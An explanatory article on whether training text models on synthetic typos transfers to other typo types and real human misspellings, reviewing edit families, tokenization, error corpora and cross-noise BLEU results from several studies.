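# Does training on one kind of typo protect text models against other typos and real misspellings?

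## Character edits, noise training and how transfer is measured

Text models take in written language and produce an output, such as a translation or a label that marks a review as favourable. Developers train many of them on carefully edited text, but users type quickly and make mistakes. The models do worse on misspelled words than on correct ones, often much worse. One easy remedy is to misspell the training text on purpose. A program changes some of the letters but leaves the correct answers unchanged, so the model learns to give the right answer despite the errors. These errors are called synthetic noise, and training on them is called noise training.

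It is less clear how far the protection extends. A program generates errors by rule, whereas a natural misspelling comes from a person, who may have mistyped the word or been wrong about its spelling. Training on random letter swaps may or may not help with either kind of mistake. Improvement on a kind of error absent from the training noise is called transfer.

### Seven ways to misspell "doctor"

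A character edit is a change to the letters of a word, and an edit family is a group of edits that follow the same rule. In their survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) list seven families that recur across papers and warn that the names for these families are not standard. The examples below apply each family to the same word.

| Edit family | Rule | "doctor" becomes | Edit distance |
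|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | remove a letter | docor | 1 |
| Insertion | add a random letter | doctxor | 1 |
| Substitution | replace a letter with a random one | doqtor | 1 |
| Neighbour swap | exchange two adjacent letters | doctro | 2 |
| Adjacent key | replace a letter with one from a nearby key | dovtor | 1 |
| Scrambled middle | reorder all letters but the first and last | dtocor | 2 |
| Full scramble | reorder all letters | cotrod | 4 |

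Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. A neighbour swap counts as two edits, although the typist makes only one slip. The distance for a scramble depends on the random order it produces.

Two papers can use the same name for slightly different rules. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) make one swap per word, skip words of fewer than four letters, and never move the first or last letter, so their program would never turn "doctor" into "doctro". In *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*, Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017) go through the word from left to right and swap at each position with a fixed probability, so a letter can move several places. Definitions of adjacent-key errors also vary. Belinkov and Bisk replace the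 intended letter with a neighbouring one, while the example in Sperduti and Moreo's survey keeps the intended letter and adds the neighbouring character beside it, as happens when a finger strikes two keys.

The families also differ in how many misspellings they can produce. Substituting one letter from a 26-letter alphabet gives 6 × 25 = 150 wrong versions of "doctor". Scrambling the middle gives only 11, because the four inner letters include two o's and so have 12 distinct orders, one of them correct. But the number of scrambles grows factorially with the word's length, so ten different inner letters have more than three million orders. Nobody can train a model on every misspelling of every word, so models have to generalise somewhat even within a family.

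These edits are still used. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) describes a test set for language models built from swaps, deletions, insertions and adjacent-key errors, each at five levels of severity.

### What one typo does to the input

Neural networks compute with numbers, so words must first be converted into numbers. Most current language models do this by subword tokenization, which splits text into frequent letter sequences called tokens. Each token has an ID number, which the model uses to look up a learned vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in all later computation.

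Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted byte pair encoding, a compression method, to choose the tokens. The algorithm starts from single characters. It finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a body of text, merges that pair into one new symbol, and repeats. In their toy example, the dictionary contains "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". Four merges produce the units "low" and a word-final "er", so the word "lower", which is not in the dictionary, is split into those two units. After tens of thousands of merges on real text, a common word is usually one token.

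A typo can change how a tokenizer splits a word. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared how several tokenizers split "doctor" and "doctro". GPT-4o's tokenizer keeps the correct word whole but splits the misspelling into "doct" and "ro", while Llama-3.2's splits the misspelling into "do", "ct" and "ro". The model learned its vector for "doctor" from many sentences about doctors. For the misspelling, it instead gets two or three vectors learned from whatever words contain those fragments, and nothing in the token IDs indicates that "doct" is related to "doctor".

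A typo can split a word so that one fragment rarely appears elsewhere. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "assembly" with an extra s, which splits into "ass" and "sembly". The second piece is so rare in training text that a model may have learned little about it. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a tokenizer built from web pages full of "teh" is more likely to have a token for that typo. Some models, such as ByT5, work on single bytes and don't merge them into larger tokens. ByT5's tokenizer turns both "doctor" and "doctro" into six one-letter symbols, and only the last two differ.

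The noise-training experiments at the centre of the disagreement used another design, the character CNN (for convolutional neural network), which computes a word's vector directly from its letters. In the version of Kim, Jernite and colleagues (2015), in *Character-Aware Neural Language Models*, every letter has a short vector of its own, and the network lays these side by side in the order of the word. A filter, which is a small grid of learned weights covering w letters at a time, slides along the word. At each position it gives a score for how well the letters under it match its weights, and the network keeps only the best score:

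y = maxᵢ tanh(⟨Cᵢ, H⟩ + b)

Here H is the filter, b is a learned constant, and Cᵢ is the grid of vectors for the w letters starting at position i. The angle brackets mean multiplying H and Cᵢ entry by entry and adding up the products, and tanh maps the result to the range from −1 to 1. Hundreds of filters do this in parallel, and the network joins their highest scores to form the word's vector. In effect, each filter detects one short letter sequence anywhere in the word.

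A character CNN with filters three letters wide reads "doctor" as doc, oct, cto and tor, and the typo "doctro" as doc, oct, ctr and tro. A filter tuned to "doc" gives both words the same score, while one tuned to "tor" finds at best a partial match in "doctro". The CNN therefore keeps some of its information about the word, whereas GPT-4o's tokenizer replaces one token with two unrelated ones. How much the CNN keeps depends on the width of the filters. Belinkov and Bisk used 1,000 filters, all six letters wide, so a single window covers the whole of "doctor", including any typo. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) warn in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* that the vector for a misspelled word may then be radically different from the vector for the clean one.

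### Noise training, step by step

Suppose the training data pair the English sentence "The doctor is late" with a French translation. In the recipe of Karpukhin and colleagues, each English word has a 60 percent chance of staying clean and a 10 percent chance each of undergoing a deletion, insertion, substitution or neighbour swap. If "doctor" draws a swap, the program swaps two neighbouring letters at a random place in the word, and the sentence might become "The dcotor is late". The program edits the raw text before any tokenizer or character CNN processes it.

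The French sentence stays the same when the English is corrupted. Heigold and colleagues considered the alternative of faithfully translating corrupted English into corrupted French, but decided that the system should preserve the intended meaning whatever the noise. Training then proceeds as usual. The model translates the damaged sentence, the training procedure compares the result with the correct French, and small adjustments to the weights bring the two closer together. Over many sentences the model comes to treat "dcotor" and "doctor" more alike, because both have to lead to the same output.

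Training methods differ in how much noise they add and how often they redraw it. Karpukhin and colleagues drew new noise on every pass through the data, so a sentence rarely had the same errors twice. Belinkov and Bisk made one fixed noisy copy of the training set for each kind of noise and trained on that instead of the original. They also added far more noise, editing every word that the rule for that kind allowed. When they combined kinds, they picked one at random for each sentence.

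The method can be applied to language models that are already trained. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) continues training such models on noisy text, adjusting only the upper layers.

### Four tests, from easy to hard

The easiest test of a noise-trained model uses the same edit family as in training, on sentences the model has not seen. Heigold and colleagues call these conditions matched. A good score means that the model has learned to handle that edit family, but it may not handle others.

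Testing a model on a held-out family of typos, one absent from its training noise, is more demanding, but how much more depends on the pair of families. A neighbour swap inside a word is one possible scramble of its middle letters, so if a model is trained on scrambles and tested on swaps, the test errors differ little from the training noise. The difference is larger for a model trained on swaps and tested on adjacent-key errors, because those errors introduce letters that the word never contained, which reordering cannot do. A result for one pair of families is therefore weak evidence about another.

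In both of these tests, a program generates the errors. To get closer to the errors people make, researchers use inserted natural errors. They collect misspellings that someone has corrected, from sources such as Wikipedia edit histories or language learners' marked essays, and list the errors recorded for each correct word in a table. A program then replaces every word in a clean test set that has an entry in the table with one of its recorded errors, chosen at random if there are several. Belinkov and Bisk's German table had entries for only 1,344 words, but these made up 40 percent of the words in the test set.

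Several papers call the result "natural noise". Sperduti and Moreo prefer "hybrid", because the misspellings are real but their placement is artificial. They are inserted into sentences whose writers didn't make those errors. A uniform draw makes a rare error as likely as a common one. The experimenter also sets the error rate, which can far exceed that of a careless writer.

The hardest test uses text exactly as people typed it, such as Reddit posts, instead of errors generated by a program. Misspellings then come mixed with slang, new names, loose grammar and emoticons, and training on character edits was never meant to help with most of these. Such text also usually has no matching version with only the spelling corrected, so no one can tell how much of a poor score is due to spelling. Sperduti and Moreo describe one way around this, in which Ravichander and colleagues asked people to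 retype existing questions without correcting their mistakes. This produces real typos and a clean original for each question.

### Scores and the share recovered

Most of the early experiments are in machine translation, where the usual score is BLEU. BLEU counts how many of the words and short word sequences in a machine translation also occur in a human translation of the same text, and lowers the score if the machine translation is too short. Scores run from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning a closer match to the human translation.

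A rise of five BLEU points means one thing if noise had cost the model six points and another if it had cost thirty. The share recovered takes account of this by expressing the gain as a fraction of the loss:

share recovered = (noisy score after noise training − noisy score before) ÷ (clean score before − noisy score before)

The benefit of noise training can be measured as the share of the lost score that it recovers. Suppose a model scores 40 on clean text and 20 on the same text with errors, and noise training raises the second score to 30. Training has recovered 10 of the 20 lost points, a share of one half. A share of 0 means that training did nothing for the score on noisy text, and a negative share means that it lowered that score. Karpukhin and colleagues reported their gains in this form, and it works for other scores too. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), noise lowers a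 classifier's accuracy on Portuguese text from 0.964 to 0.930, and noise training raises it to 0.946, recovering 0.016 of the 0.034 lost, or just under half.

The share of the lost score that a model recovers is only a rough way to compare studies. Suppose one model's translation score falls from 40 to 10 on noisy text and then rises to 25, while another's falls from 40 to 30 and then rises to 34. The first has recovered half its loss and the second only 40 percent, yet the second translates noisy text better by nine points. The error rate of the test text matters just as much. If the text has so few errors that the score falls only from 40 to 38, a gain of half a point counts as a quarter of the loss, and two training runs of the same model can differ by that much through chance alone. Error rates vary even within one paper. When Karpukhin and colleagues replaced every word for which they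 had a recorded error, they changed 25 percent of the words in their Czech test set, 39 percent in the German and 54 percent in the French.

The formula also leaves out any drop in the score on clean text. If noise training had lowered the first example's clean score from 40 to 35, the share recovered would still be one half, so the clean score after training should be reported beside it. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) and Altıntaş and colleagues use a different fraction that is easy to confuse with this share. They divide the loss by the clean score, which measures how much noise lowers a model's score, not how much of that loss training recovers.

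Belinkov and Bisk concluded that training on synthetic noise does not prepare a translation model for inserted natural errors, while Karpukhin and colleagues concluded that the right mixture of random edits does. Both groups used character CNNs, the same collection of translated talks and largely the same records of human error, so the most likely explanations for the disagreement are differences in the choice of edits, the amount of edits and the rest of the model.

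## What real misspellings consist of

Whether noise training helps with human errors depends partly on how closely a program's edits resemble them. Some errors are easy for a program to imitate, such as "teh" for "the", which swaps two neighbouring letters. But a writer who puts "nacherly" for "naturally" has spelled the word by ear, and no simple rule for swapping or deleting letters produces that misspelling. Researchers have counted human errors since the 1960s, mostly to build spelling correctors, and their counts give some idea of how common each kind is.

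### Slips, misconceptions and deliberate respellings

Kukich (1992), in *Techniques for Automatically Correcting Words in Text*, separates typographic errors from cognitive ones. In a typographic error, the writer knows the spelling but mistypes it, as in "speel" for "spell". In a cognitive error, the writer has the wrong spelling in mind, as in "recieve" for "receive". Phonetic errors, such as "abiss" for "abyss", are cognitive errors in which the writer chooses letters that sound right. The misspelling alone often doesn't reveal its cause, since a good speller can type "recieve" by accident. Sperduti and Moreo report that linguists make much the same distinction, using "error" when the writer lacks the knowledge and "mistake" when the writer is tired or careless.

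Typing slips depend on the keyboard and the typist's hands. Grudin (1983), in *Error Patterns in Novice and Skilled Transcription Typing*, studied people copying out text. According to Kukich's account, 58 percent of the wrong letters they typed were next to the right one on the keyboard. Typists were also more likely to replace a rare letter with a common neighbour than the reverse. Most of the experts' errors were extra letters from hitting two adjacent keys at once, while novices mostly hit the wrong key. Grudin also discusses slips to the mirror-image key on the other half of the keyboard, such as "k" for "d". A program that replaces letters with random neighbours reflects the keyboard layout but doesn't reproduce these other patterns.

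Errors of knowledge follow sounds and spelling rules instead. Kukich describes a collection of 1,377 errors, a large part of which fitted 17 rules. For example, writers leave out the "h" after "c" or "g", as in "tecniques" and "agast", and they double single consonants or make double ones single. Names are harder still. When ten Dutch speakers wrote down 123 surnames from a recording, 38 percent of their spellings were wrong although they matched the sound.

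People learning a language also make grammatical errors. The Czech essays that Belinkov and Bisk used contain wrong case endings, wrong pronouns and colloquial forms. One learner error is "matke" for "matce", a form of the word for "mother". The writer used the right ending but missed the change from "k" to "c" that Czech requires before it.

Other respellings are deliberate. Le, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *CRYPTEXT*, collected examples from social media, including "suic1de", which can get past a platform's filter, and "democRATs", which adds an insult. Writers also hyphenate words ("mus-lim") or repeat letters for emphasis. The effect on a model depends on how it processes text. For example, a model that converts its input to lower case receives "democRATs" as the ordinary word.

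### The same errors counted by cause and by form

Belinkov and Bisk sorted about 40 errors from their German collection by hand. They attributed 34 percent to the sounds of German and 32 percent to omitted letters. The rest were wrong verb forms, swapped letters, inserted letters, spelling variants and a few that fit none of these categories, such as "Deitellhandfachfrau" for "Detailhandelsfachfrau", a woman trained in retail.

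The two largest categories contain only about 14 and 13 of the 40 errors, so their order could easily be due to chance. Even if the 40 were a random sample, the true share of phonetic errors could be anywhere from about a fifth to a half. The categories also overlap. Belinkov and Bisk list "erfaren" for "erfahren" as an omission, but the missing "h" is silent, so the writer may well have spelled the word by ear.

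*On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) counted how many of the errors in the same Czech, German and French collections a program could produce with four kinds of edit: flips (the paper's word for substitutions), insertions, deletions and swaps. These accounted for 64 percent of the Czech errors, 80 percent of the German and 70 percent of the French. Enough edits can turn any word into any other, so the remaining errors presumably change too much of the word.

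A single swap was the rarest of the four operations in all three languages. Because a swap can also be described as two substitutions, Ebrahimi and colleagues separated single swaps from other errors with two substitutions.

It may seem odd that four mechanical operations cover 80 percent of the German errors when a third of the hand-sorted sample came from the sounds of the language. But Belinkov and Bisk asked why the writer went wrong, and Ebrahimi and colleagues asked which letters changed. Most of the German examples have a simple answer to both questions:

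| Intended word | Misspelling | Likely cause | Change to the letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tut | Tud | final "d" sounds like "t" | one substitution |
| Trotzdem | Trozdem | "z" sounds like "tz" | one deletion |
| gekriegt | gekrigt | unsure how to mark a long vowel | one deletion |
| selbst | sebst | omitted letter | one deletion |
| Eltern | Eltren | swapped letters | one neighbour swap |
| wohnt | wonnen | wrong verb form | three edits |

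Random edits can therefore produce most recorded errors, but they seldom do. With a 26-letter alphabet, replacing one letter of "Tut" can give 75 wrong versions. "Tud" is only one of them, and most of the others don't look like anything a German speaker would write.

In English too, human misspellings mostly look like possible words, while a large share of random substitutions do not. Kukich cites two findings that support this. Harmon calculated in 1972 that 70 percent of random letter substitutions create at least one pair of neighbouring letters that never occurs in ordinary published English, such as the "qt" in "doqtor". Zamora and colleagues later tried to detect 50,000 real misspellings by their unusual three-letter sequences. Their method could not reliably tell misspellings from correct words, although it could locate the mistake in a word already known to be wrong.

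The choice of edit families matters even more than the choice of letters within them. Belinkov and Bisk's four synthetic families were swaps, two kinds of scramble and adjacent-key replacements. All four leave the length of a word unchanged, so they can't turn "selbst" into "sebst" or "Trotzdem" into "Trozdem". Belinkov and Bisk thought the lack of phonetic errors and omissions helped explain why their synthetic training had failed on natural errors. Karpukhin and colleagues included deletions and insertions in their mixture.

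### How much of the word people get wrong

The best-known count of English misspellings supports the use of simple edits. *A Technique for Computer Detection and Correction of Spelling Errors* (Damerau, 1964) describes a corrector that assumes each unknown word has one wrong, missing or extra letter, or one swap of neighbouring letters. According to Kukich, about 80 percent of the misspelled words Damerau examined fit that description.

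The share of misspellings that contain only one mistake varies with the writers and the setting. Pollock and Zamora (1983) extracted more than 50,000 misspellings from 25 million words of scientific and scholarly databases, and found that 90 to 95 percent contained a single mistake. But Kukich reports that Mitton found more than one mistake in 31 percent of the misspellings in 925 handwritten school essays. Professionals have usually worked on database text, and they make mostly typing slips. School pupils often don't know the spelling, and a guess by ear can be wrong in several places. *Spellcheckers*, an article on correction software, gives the example "Mother pord the tea", where "pord" lacks two letters of "poured".

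Kukich reports that omission was the most common type of misspelling in Pollock and Zamora's databases, at 34 percent of the total. The main cause of insertions was accidentally doubling a letter. A program that inserts letters at random will rarely double one, because the inserted letter has to match a letter next to it.

Even the position of errors depends on the setting. Only 3.3 percent of the misspellings in those databases involved the first letter, against 7 percent in the school essays and 15 percent in a collection of typed conversations that Kukich studied. Synthetic noise that never changes the first letter therefore imitates edited prose fairly well but chat less well. In *Patterns of misspellings in L2 and L1 English*, Flor, Futagi and colleagues studied 3,000 examination essays by native and non-native writers of English and found fewer misspellings in essays with higher scores.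 Because errors vary with both setting and skill, a noise generator has no single natural distribution to copy.

### What the error collections leave out

Belinkov and Bisk took their French errors from the edit history of Wikipedia, which gave them wrong versions of 65,156 words. Most of the edits in that collection corrected accents, homophones (words that sound alike but differ in spelling) or verb endings. Their German list combines Wikipedia revisions with essays by language learners. The Czech list, with 6,036 words, comes entirely from essays by non-native writers.

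A revision history leaves out errors that the writer fixed before saving and errors that nobody noticed later. Essays marked by experts don't depend on a chance reader spotting the errors, but they overstate the grammatical trouble that a native speaker would have. None of these sources records native speakers typing messages in a hurry, which is when many users would want a robust model.

The German and Czech lists are also short, and they cover short words better than long ones. For words longer than four letters, coverage falls from 40 to 25 percent in the German list and from 51 to 32 percent in the Czech list. Long words can be misspelled in more ways, so the lists probably underrepresent the more complicated errors.

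Belinkov and Bisk also only replaced one word with one other word, although several of their sources include longer corrections. This excludes missing and extra spaces, which a noise generator that handles one word at a time also never produces. In Kukich's typed conversations, which came from deaf users of text telephones, 13 percent of the misspellings that were not themselves words were words run together, such as "ofthe", and another 2 percent were words split in two, such as "sp ent".

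Many researchers find misspellings by looking for strings that are not in a dictionary, so their collections miss every error that happens to be another word. Mitton, who read the school essays for both kinds of error, found that 40 percent of the misspellings were real words, such as "he" for "her". Homophones played a part in 44 percent of all the errors. Belinkov and Bisk's German sample also includes a real-word error, "zieht" (pulls) for "sieht" (sees). A translation model can translate "zieht" as it stands, and only the rest of the sentence can show that the writer meant something else. Random edits sometimes produce real words, but they seldom swap two similar-sounding words as people do.

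### Errors that typists fix before anyone sees them

Baba and Suzuki (2012), in *How Are Spelling Errors Generated and Corrected?*, recorded the errors that writers correct as they type, which don't appear in finished text. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to describe photographs or to invent words for the people and animals in them to say. The text box logged every keystroke and disabled the mouse and arrow keys, so workers could correct themselves only with the backspace key. If a worker typed "misssp", pressed backspace twice and went on with "pell", they recorded "missspell" as an error for "misspell". They kept only pairs of error and correction within an edit distance of two, which left 44,104 pairs in English.

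They then compared these corrected errors with 10,608 common misspellings listed on Wikipedia and a spelling website. Substitutions were the most common type among the corrected errors, while deletions were the most common on the lists. The listed errors clustered in the middle of words, where readers notice them less, whereas typists corrected many at the beginning and end. The listed misspellings were especially likely to drop one letter of a double, as in "tomorow", and they swapped one vowel for another ("visable") far more often than one consonant for another ("eazy"). The corrected errors showed neither tendency.

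The pattern suggests that typists correct conspicuous errors and leave those that look or sound nearly right. If so, random substitutions resemble the errors people correct more than the ones that remain in finished text. Dropping letters from the middle of a word matches the remaining errors better.

This comparison is imperfect, though, because the logs and the lists come from different people, and the logs contain every occurrence of an error while the lists include each misspelling once. The lists also favour misconceptions over slips, because people compile them from errors they consider worth warning about. A stronger test would compare the errors that workers fixed with those the same workers left in their own descriptions.

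Kukich expected spelling checkers to remove many of the misspellings that are not in the dictionary, which would raise the share of real-word errors among those left. Error counts from the 1960s to the 1980s may therefore overstate the share of simple typos among today's errors.

### Machine-made respellings and real comments

Another way to judge synthetic edits is to look for them in human-written text. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) did this in *Perturbations in the Wild* for programs that respell offensive words to fool automatic moderation. One of these programs, TextBugger, imitates typos by swapping letters, deleting them or replacing them with neighbouring ones on the keyboard. It also replaces letters with similar-looking symbols.

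For Reddit, Le and colleagues generated every respelling that TextBugger could make of five very common offensive words. Of these 244 respellings, 126 (51.6 percent) had each been used by at least 50 commenters. For news sites, they started from more than 3,000 offensive words and searched 34 million comments for about 152,000 respellings, of which only 7.1 percent appeared. Much of the gap probably comes from the design of the two tests, because people have far more occasions to respell a common swear word across billions of Reddit comments than a rare insult under a news article.

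Le and colleagues' own program, ANTHRO, takes its respellings from 18 million sentences of online text, choosing those that sound like the original word and differ from it by few letters. Even so, only 55.7 percent of its respellings appeared in the news comments, so a respelling's absence there doesn't prove that people never write it. TextBugger's share was still far lower, at 7.1 percent. Other programs did worse, including VIPER, which adds accents to letters and reached 3.2 percent on Reddit and 0.13 percent on the news sites.

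Le and colleagues also trained a classifier on human respellings from the news comments, then attacked it with ANTHRO's respellings from the separate 18 million sentences. The training cut the attack's success rate on hate speech from 82 to 30 percent. When the attacker could also choose from TextBugger's edits, the trained classifier still failed on 72 percent of toxic comments and 67 percent of cyberbullying texts.

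## Experiments that train on one kind of edit and test on another

A direct way to measure transfer is to train a separate model on each kind of edit and then test every model on all of them. The scores form a grid, with a row for each kind of training edit and a column for each kind of test edit. Training and test edits match on the diagonal. Comparing the other cells with the scores of a baseline model, which has the same design but is trained only on clean text, shows how much training on one kind of edit helps with another.

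### Swaps, scrambles and random letters

Heigold and colleagues trained models on each of three kinds of edit and tested them on the others. The task was morphological tagging, which labels each word with its part of speech and grammatical features such as number or tense. Neighbour swaps exchanged adjacent characters, with a 10 percent chance of a swap at each position. Scrambling shuffled the middle of every word. Random substitution replaced 10 percent of the characters with any other character, including digits and punctuation, so "went" could become "wen+".

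The baseline labelled about 95 percent of the words correctly in clean English text and about 80 percent in noisy text. Training on the same noise as in the test brought accuracy back above 90 percent. Heigold and colleagues plotted the other combinations in a bar chart and described them in approximate terms:

| Training noise | Test on swaps | Test on scrambled middles | Test on random substitutions |
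|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour swaps | above 90 percent | about 10 points above baseline | slightly below baseline |
| Random substitutions | above baseline | above baseline | above 90 percent |

Swaps and scrambles both only reorder letters, so it makes sense that training on one helps with the other. Substitutions keep the order but replace some letters. But similarity can't explain the whole table, because training on substitutions helped with reordered letters, while training on reordered letters made the model slightly worse at handling substitutions.

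Heigold and colleagues concluded that a mismatch between training and test in the type of error can hurt performance more than a mismatch in how frequent the errors are. In a German experiment, they trained taggers with 10, 20 or 30 percent of the characters substituted, which ranges from about one typo in every second word to about two per word. The three taggers performed similarly at any given level of test noise.

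Their German-to-English translation experiment mixed the families in training. They started with two trained models, one that used subword tokens and one that built each word from its characters. They trained both further on a mixture in which half the sentences were clean, a fifth had swaps, a fifth had substitutions and a tenth had scrambled words, then tested them on each kind of noise alone. Although this training covered every family in the test, how much each model improved still depended on how it represented words.

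| Test noise | Subword model, BLEU before and after | Share recovered | Character model, BLEU before and after | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour swaps | 19.8 → 25.0 | 44% | 25.0 → 29.2 | 74% |
| Scrambled middles | 3.6 → 9.4 | 21% | 5.4 → 20.0 | 58% |
| Random substitutions | 16.1 → 22.5 | 41% | 21.7 → 27.1 | 60% |

The character model's score on clean text also barely dropped (30.7 before, 30.6 after), while the subword model's fell from 31.6 to 30.4. When a study finds little benefit from noise training, the tokenizer may therefore be part of the reason.

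### A full grid for translation

Belinkov and Bisk built a much larger grid, with four synthetic families and inserted natural errors, for translation into English from French, German and Czech. All the models in it are character CNNs. These are the BLEU scores for French:

| Training text | Clean | Neighbour swap | Scrambled middle | Full scramble | Adjacent key | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
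| Clean (baseline) | 42.54 | 10.52 | 9.71 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Neighbour swap | 39.01 | 42.56 | 33.64 | 2.72 | 4.85 | 16.43 |
| Scrambled middle | 42.46 | 42.19 | 42.17 | 3.36 | 6.20 | 18.22 |
| Full scramble | 39.53 | 39.46 | 39.13 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 |
| Adjacent key | 38.49 | 10.56 | 8.69 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
| Natural errors | 28.77 | 12.45 | 8.39 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
| Full scramble and adjacent key | 39.23 | 38.85 | 38.89 | 39.13 | 38.22 | 18.71 |

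Training on the same kind of edit used in the test works very well here. The model trained on full scrambles scores 39.73 when translating fully scrambled French, less than three points below the baseline's score on clean French.

Among the three kinds of reordering, transfer is mostly from full scrambles to the two milder kinds. The model trained on full scrambles scores above 39 on both swaps and scrambled middles, although it wasn't trained on either one separately. The model trained on swaps scores only 2.72 on full scrambles but 33.64 on scrambled middles, probably because swaps and scrambled middles often change short words in the same way. A four-letter word has two inner letters, so scrambling its middle either swaps them or leaves them alone. Full scrambles also move the first and last letters and change words of two or three letters, which the milder rules don't do.

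None of this training helps with keyboard errors. The model trained on full scrambles scores 3.11 on them, against 8.26 for a baseline trained without typos. Across the three languages, Belinkov and Bisk trained 15 character CNNs on noise that did not include keyboard errors, and all 15 scored below the baseline when tested on keyboard errors.

Training on keyboard typos barely helps with reordered letters. It hardly changes the French score on swaps (10.56 against 10.52) and lowers the score on words with scrambled middle letters by a point. Heigold and colleagues had found that training on substitutions helped with reordering, but their substitutions could introduce any character and change several letters of a word, and their task was tagging. Belinkov and Bisk changed one letter per word to a neighbouring key.

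The paper became a standard reference for the failure of synthetic noise because of its results on natural errors. The best synthetic training for French and German was a mixture of full scrambles and keyboard errors. It raised the French score on natural errors from 17.42 to 18.71, recovering about 5 percent of the points lost to those errors, and the German score from 14.02 to 15.59, recovering about 8 percent. In Czech the same mixture lowered the score from 10.20 to 8.72, increasing the loss by about 9 percent, and none of the five kinds of synthetic training beat the baseline. Belinkov and Bisk give a single score for each combination, with no range over repeated runs, so gains of a point or so could be partly luck.

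They concluded that scrambling, keyboard errors and natural errors are three broad classes, and that training on one does not help with the others. Only models trained on natural errors translated text containing them reasonably well.

### Why training on natural errors looks so good

The French model trained on natural errors scored 36.00 on them, recovering about 74 percent of the loss, and the German model recovered 99 percent. The training and test errors came from the same lookup table, so these figures may overstate how much a developer would gain by collecting real misspellings and training on them.

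The French table has an average of 2.7 recorded misspellings for each word it covers. The program replaced 40 percent of the words in a 5.2-million-word training text, or about two million words, with misspellings drawn at random from the table, then did the same to the test text. The model has therefore very likely seen a given test misspelling many times in training, paired with its correct translation, and can learn it as it would an ordinary French word.

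Belinkov and Bisk noticed the overlap and checked whether it reduced the proportion of test words that the model had never seen. The proportion was similar for clean text and for natural errors, so the overlap had not reduced it. This rules out an unusually easy vocabulary in the noisy test, but it also means the misspelled test words were about as familiar to the model as correctly spelled words are to the baseline.

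The clean scores support this reading. The French model trained on natural errors does worse on correct French (28.77) than on misspelled French (36.00), and so do its German and Czech counterparts on their own languages. The program had replaced every word that had an entry in the table, so these models rarely saw the correct spellings of those words. They seem to have learned particular misspellings in place of the real words, and to have little ability to recognise a word misspelled in a new way. Measuring transfer from natural errors to new natural errors would require keeping some of each word's recorded misspellings out of training.

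### Adding insertions and deletions

In 2018, Ebrahimi and colleagues supplied the length-changing edits that Belinkov and Bisk's synthetic noise lacked, in a mixture of random substitutions, insertions, deletions and swaps. They used the same kind of character CNN, the same collection of translated talks and Belinkov and Bisk's own program for the scrambles, keyboard errors and natural errors. Their grid for French includes these results:

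| Training text | Clean | Natural errors | Adjacent key | Full scramble | Random mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (baseline) | 37.54 | 19.17 | 12.12 | 4.75 | 6.85 |
| Adjacent key | 33.02 | 17.30 | 35.97 | 4.63 | 7.00 |
| Full scramble | 36.06 | 18.54 | 8.31 | 36.10 | 8.76 |
| Random mix of four edits | 34.48 | 21.59 | 28.48 | 6.82 | 32.62 |
| Gradient-chosen mix | 37.15 | 23.65 | 31.18 | 7.78 | 32.72 |
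| Scramble, adjacent key and natural | 34.55 | 30.74 | 32.82 | 34.01 | 12.05 |

Training on the random mix raised the score on keyboard errors from 12.12 to 28.48, recovering 64 percent of the loss, even though the mix did not include keyboard errors as a separate category. Keyboard errors are a kind of substitution, and the mix contained substitutions of every kind. On full scrambles, which move many letters at once, the same model improved only slightly, from 4.75 to 6.82.

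On natural errors, the mix did better than anything synthetic in Belinkov and Bisk's grid, though the gains were still modest. The shares recovered in the two papers are:

| Training noise | French | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scramble and adjacent key | 5% | 8% | −9% |
| Random mix of four edits | 13% | 20% | 5% |
| Gradient-chosen mix | 24% | 31% | 16% |

The random mix had some advantage because Ebrahimi and colleagues set the proportions of its four operations from their counts of natural errors in each language, and the test errors came from the same collections. A developer without such a collection would have to guess the proportions. Still, a few proportions for each language contain far less information than a list of thousands of actual misspellings.

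The gradient-chosen mix uses the same four operations in the same proportions, but picks the edits that should hurt the model most. The method starts from the loss J, a number that measures how far the model's translation is from the correct one. The program represents each letter of the input as a row of switches, one for every letter of the alphabet, with only the right one turned on. The gradient of the loss gives, for every switch, the rate at which J would change if that switch moved a little. The estimated effect of replacing letter a with letter b at some position is then

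estimated change in loss = ∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾

where x⁽ᵃ⁾ and x⁽ᵇ⁾ are the switches for the two letters at that position. The program handles insertions, deletions and swaps in a similar way. One run of the model forward and one backward yields estimates for all possible substitutions, and the program then applies the best-ranked operation to every word at once. The estimate is rough. When Ebrahimi and colleagues compared estimated and true increases in loss on the German test set, the rank correlation was 0.61. But it is cheap enough to repeat throughout training, which takes about three times as long as usual.

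Ebrahimi and colleagues take this model's higher scores as evidence that training on harder errors prepares a model for easier ones. But their comparison doesn't isolate the difficulty of the edits. They had to include clean sentences alongside the gradient-chosen edits to get a good clean score, and they mention none in the random mix. The gradient-trained model leads the other by 2.7 points on clean French, 3.5 on clean German and 3.2 on clean Czech, but by only 2.1, 1.5 and 1.4 points on natural errors in those languages. Since the natural-error tests leave about half or more of the words intact, better translation of correctly spelled words could account for much of the lead on natural errors.

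The last row of the French grid shows that training on several families of errors does not protect a model against all errors. This model was trained on full scrambles, keyboard errors and natural errors, and scored above 30 on all three. On the random mix of single-letter edits, it scored 12.05, up from 6.85, recovering about 17 percent of the score lost to those edits. The corresponding German and Czech models recovered about 14 percent each. The French model's training data included deletions and insertions only where the recorded human errors contained them.

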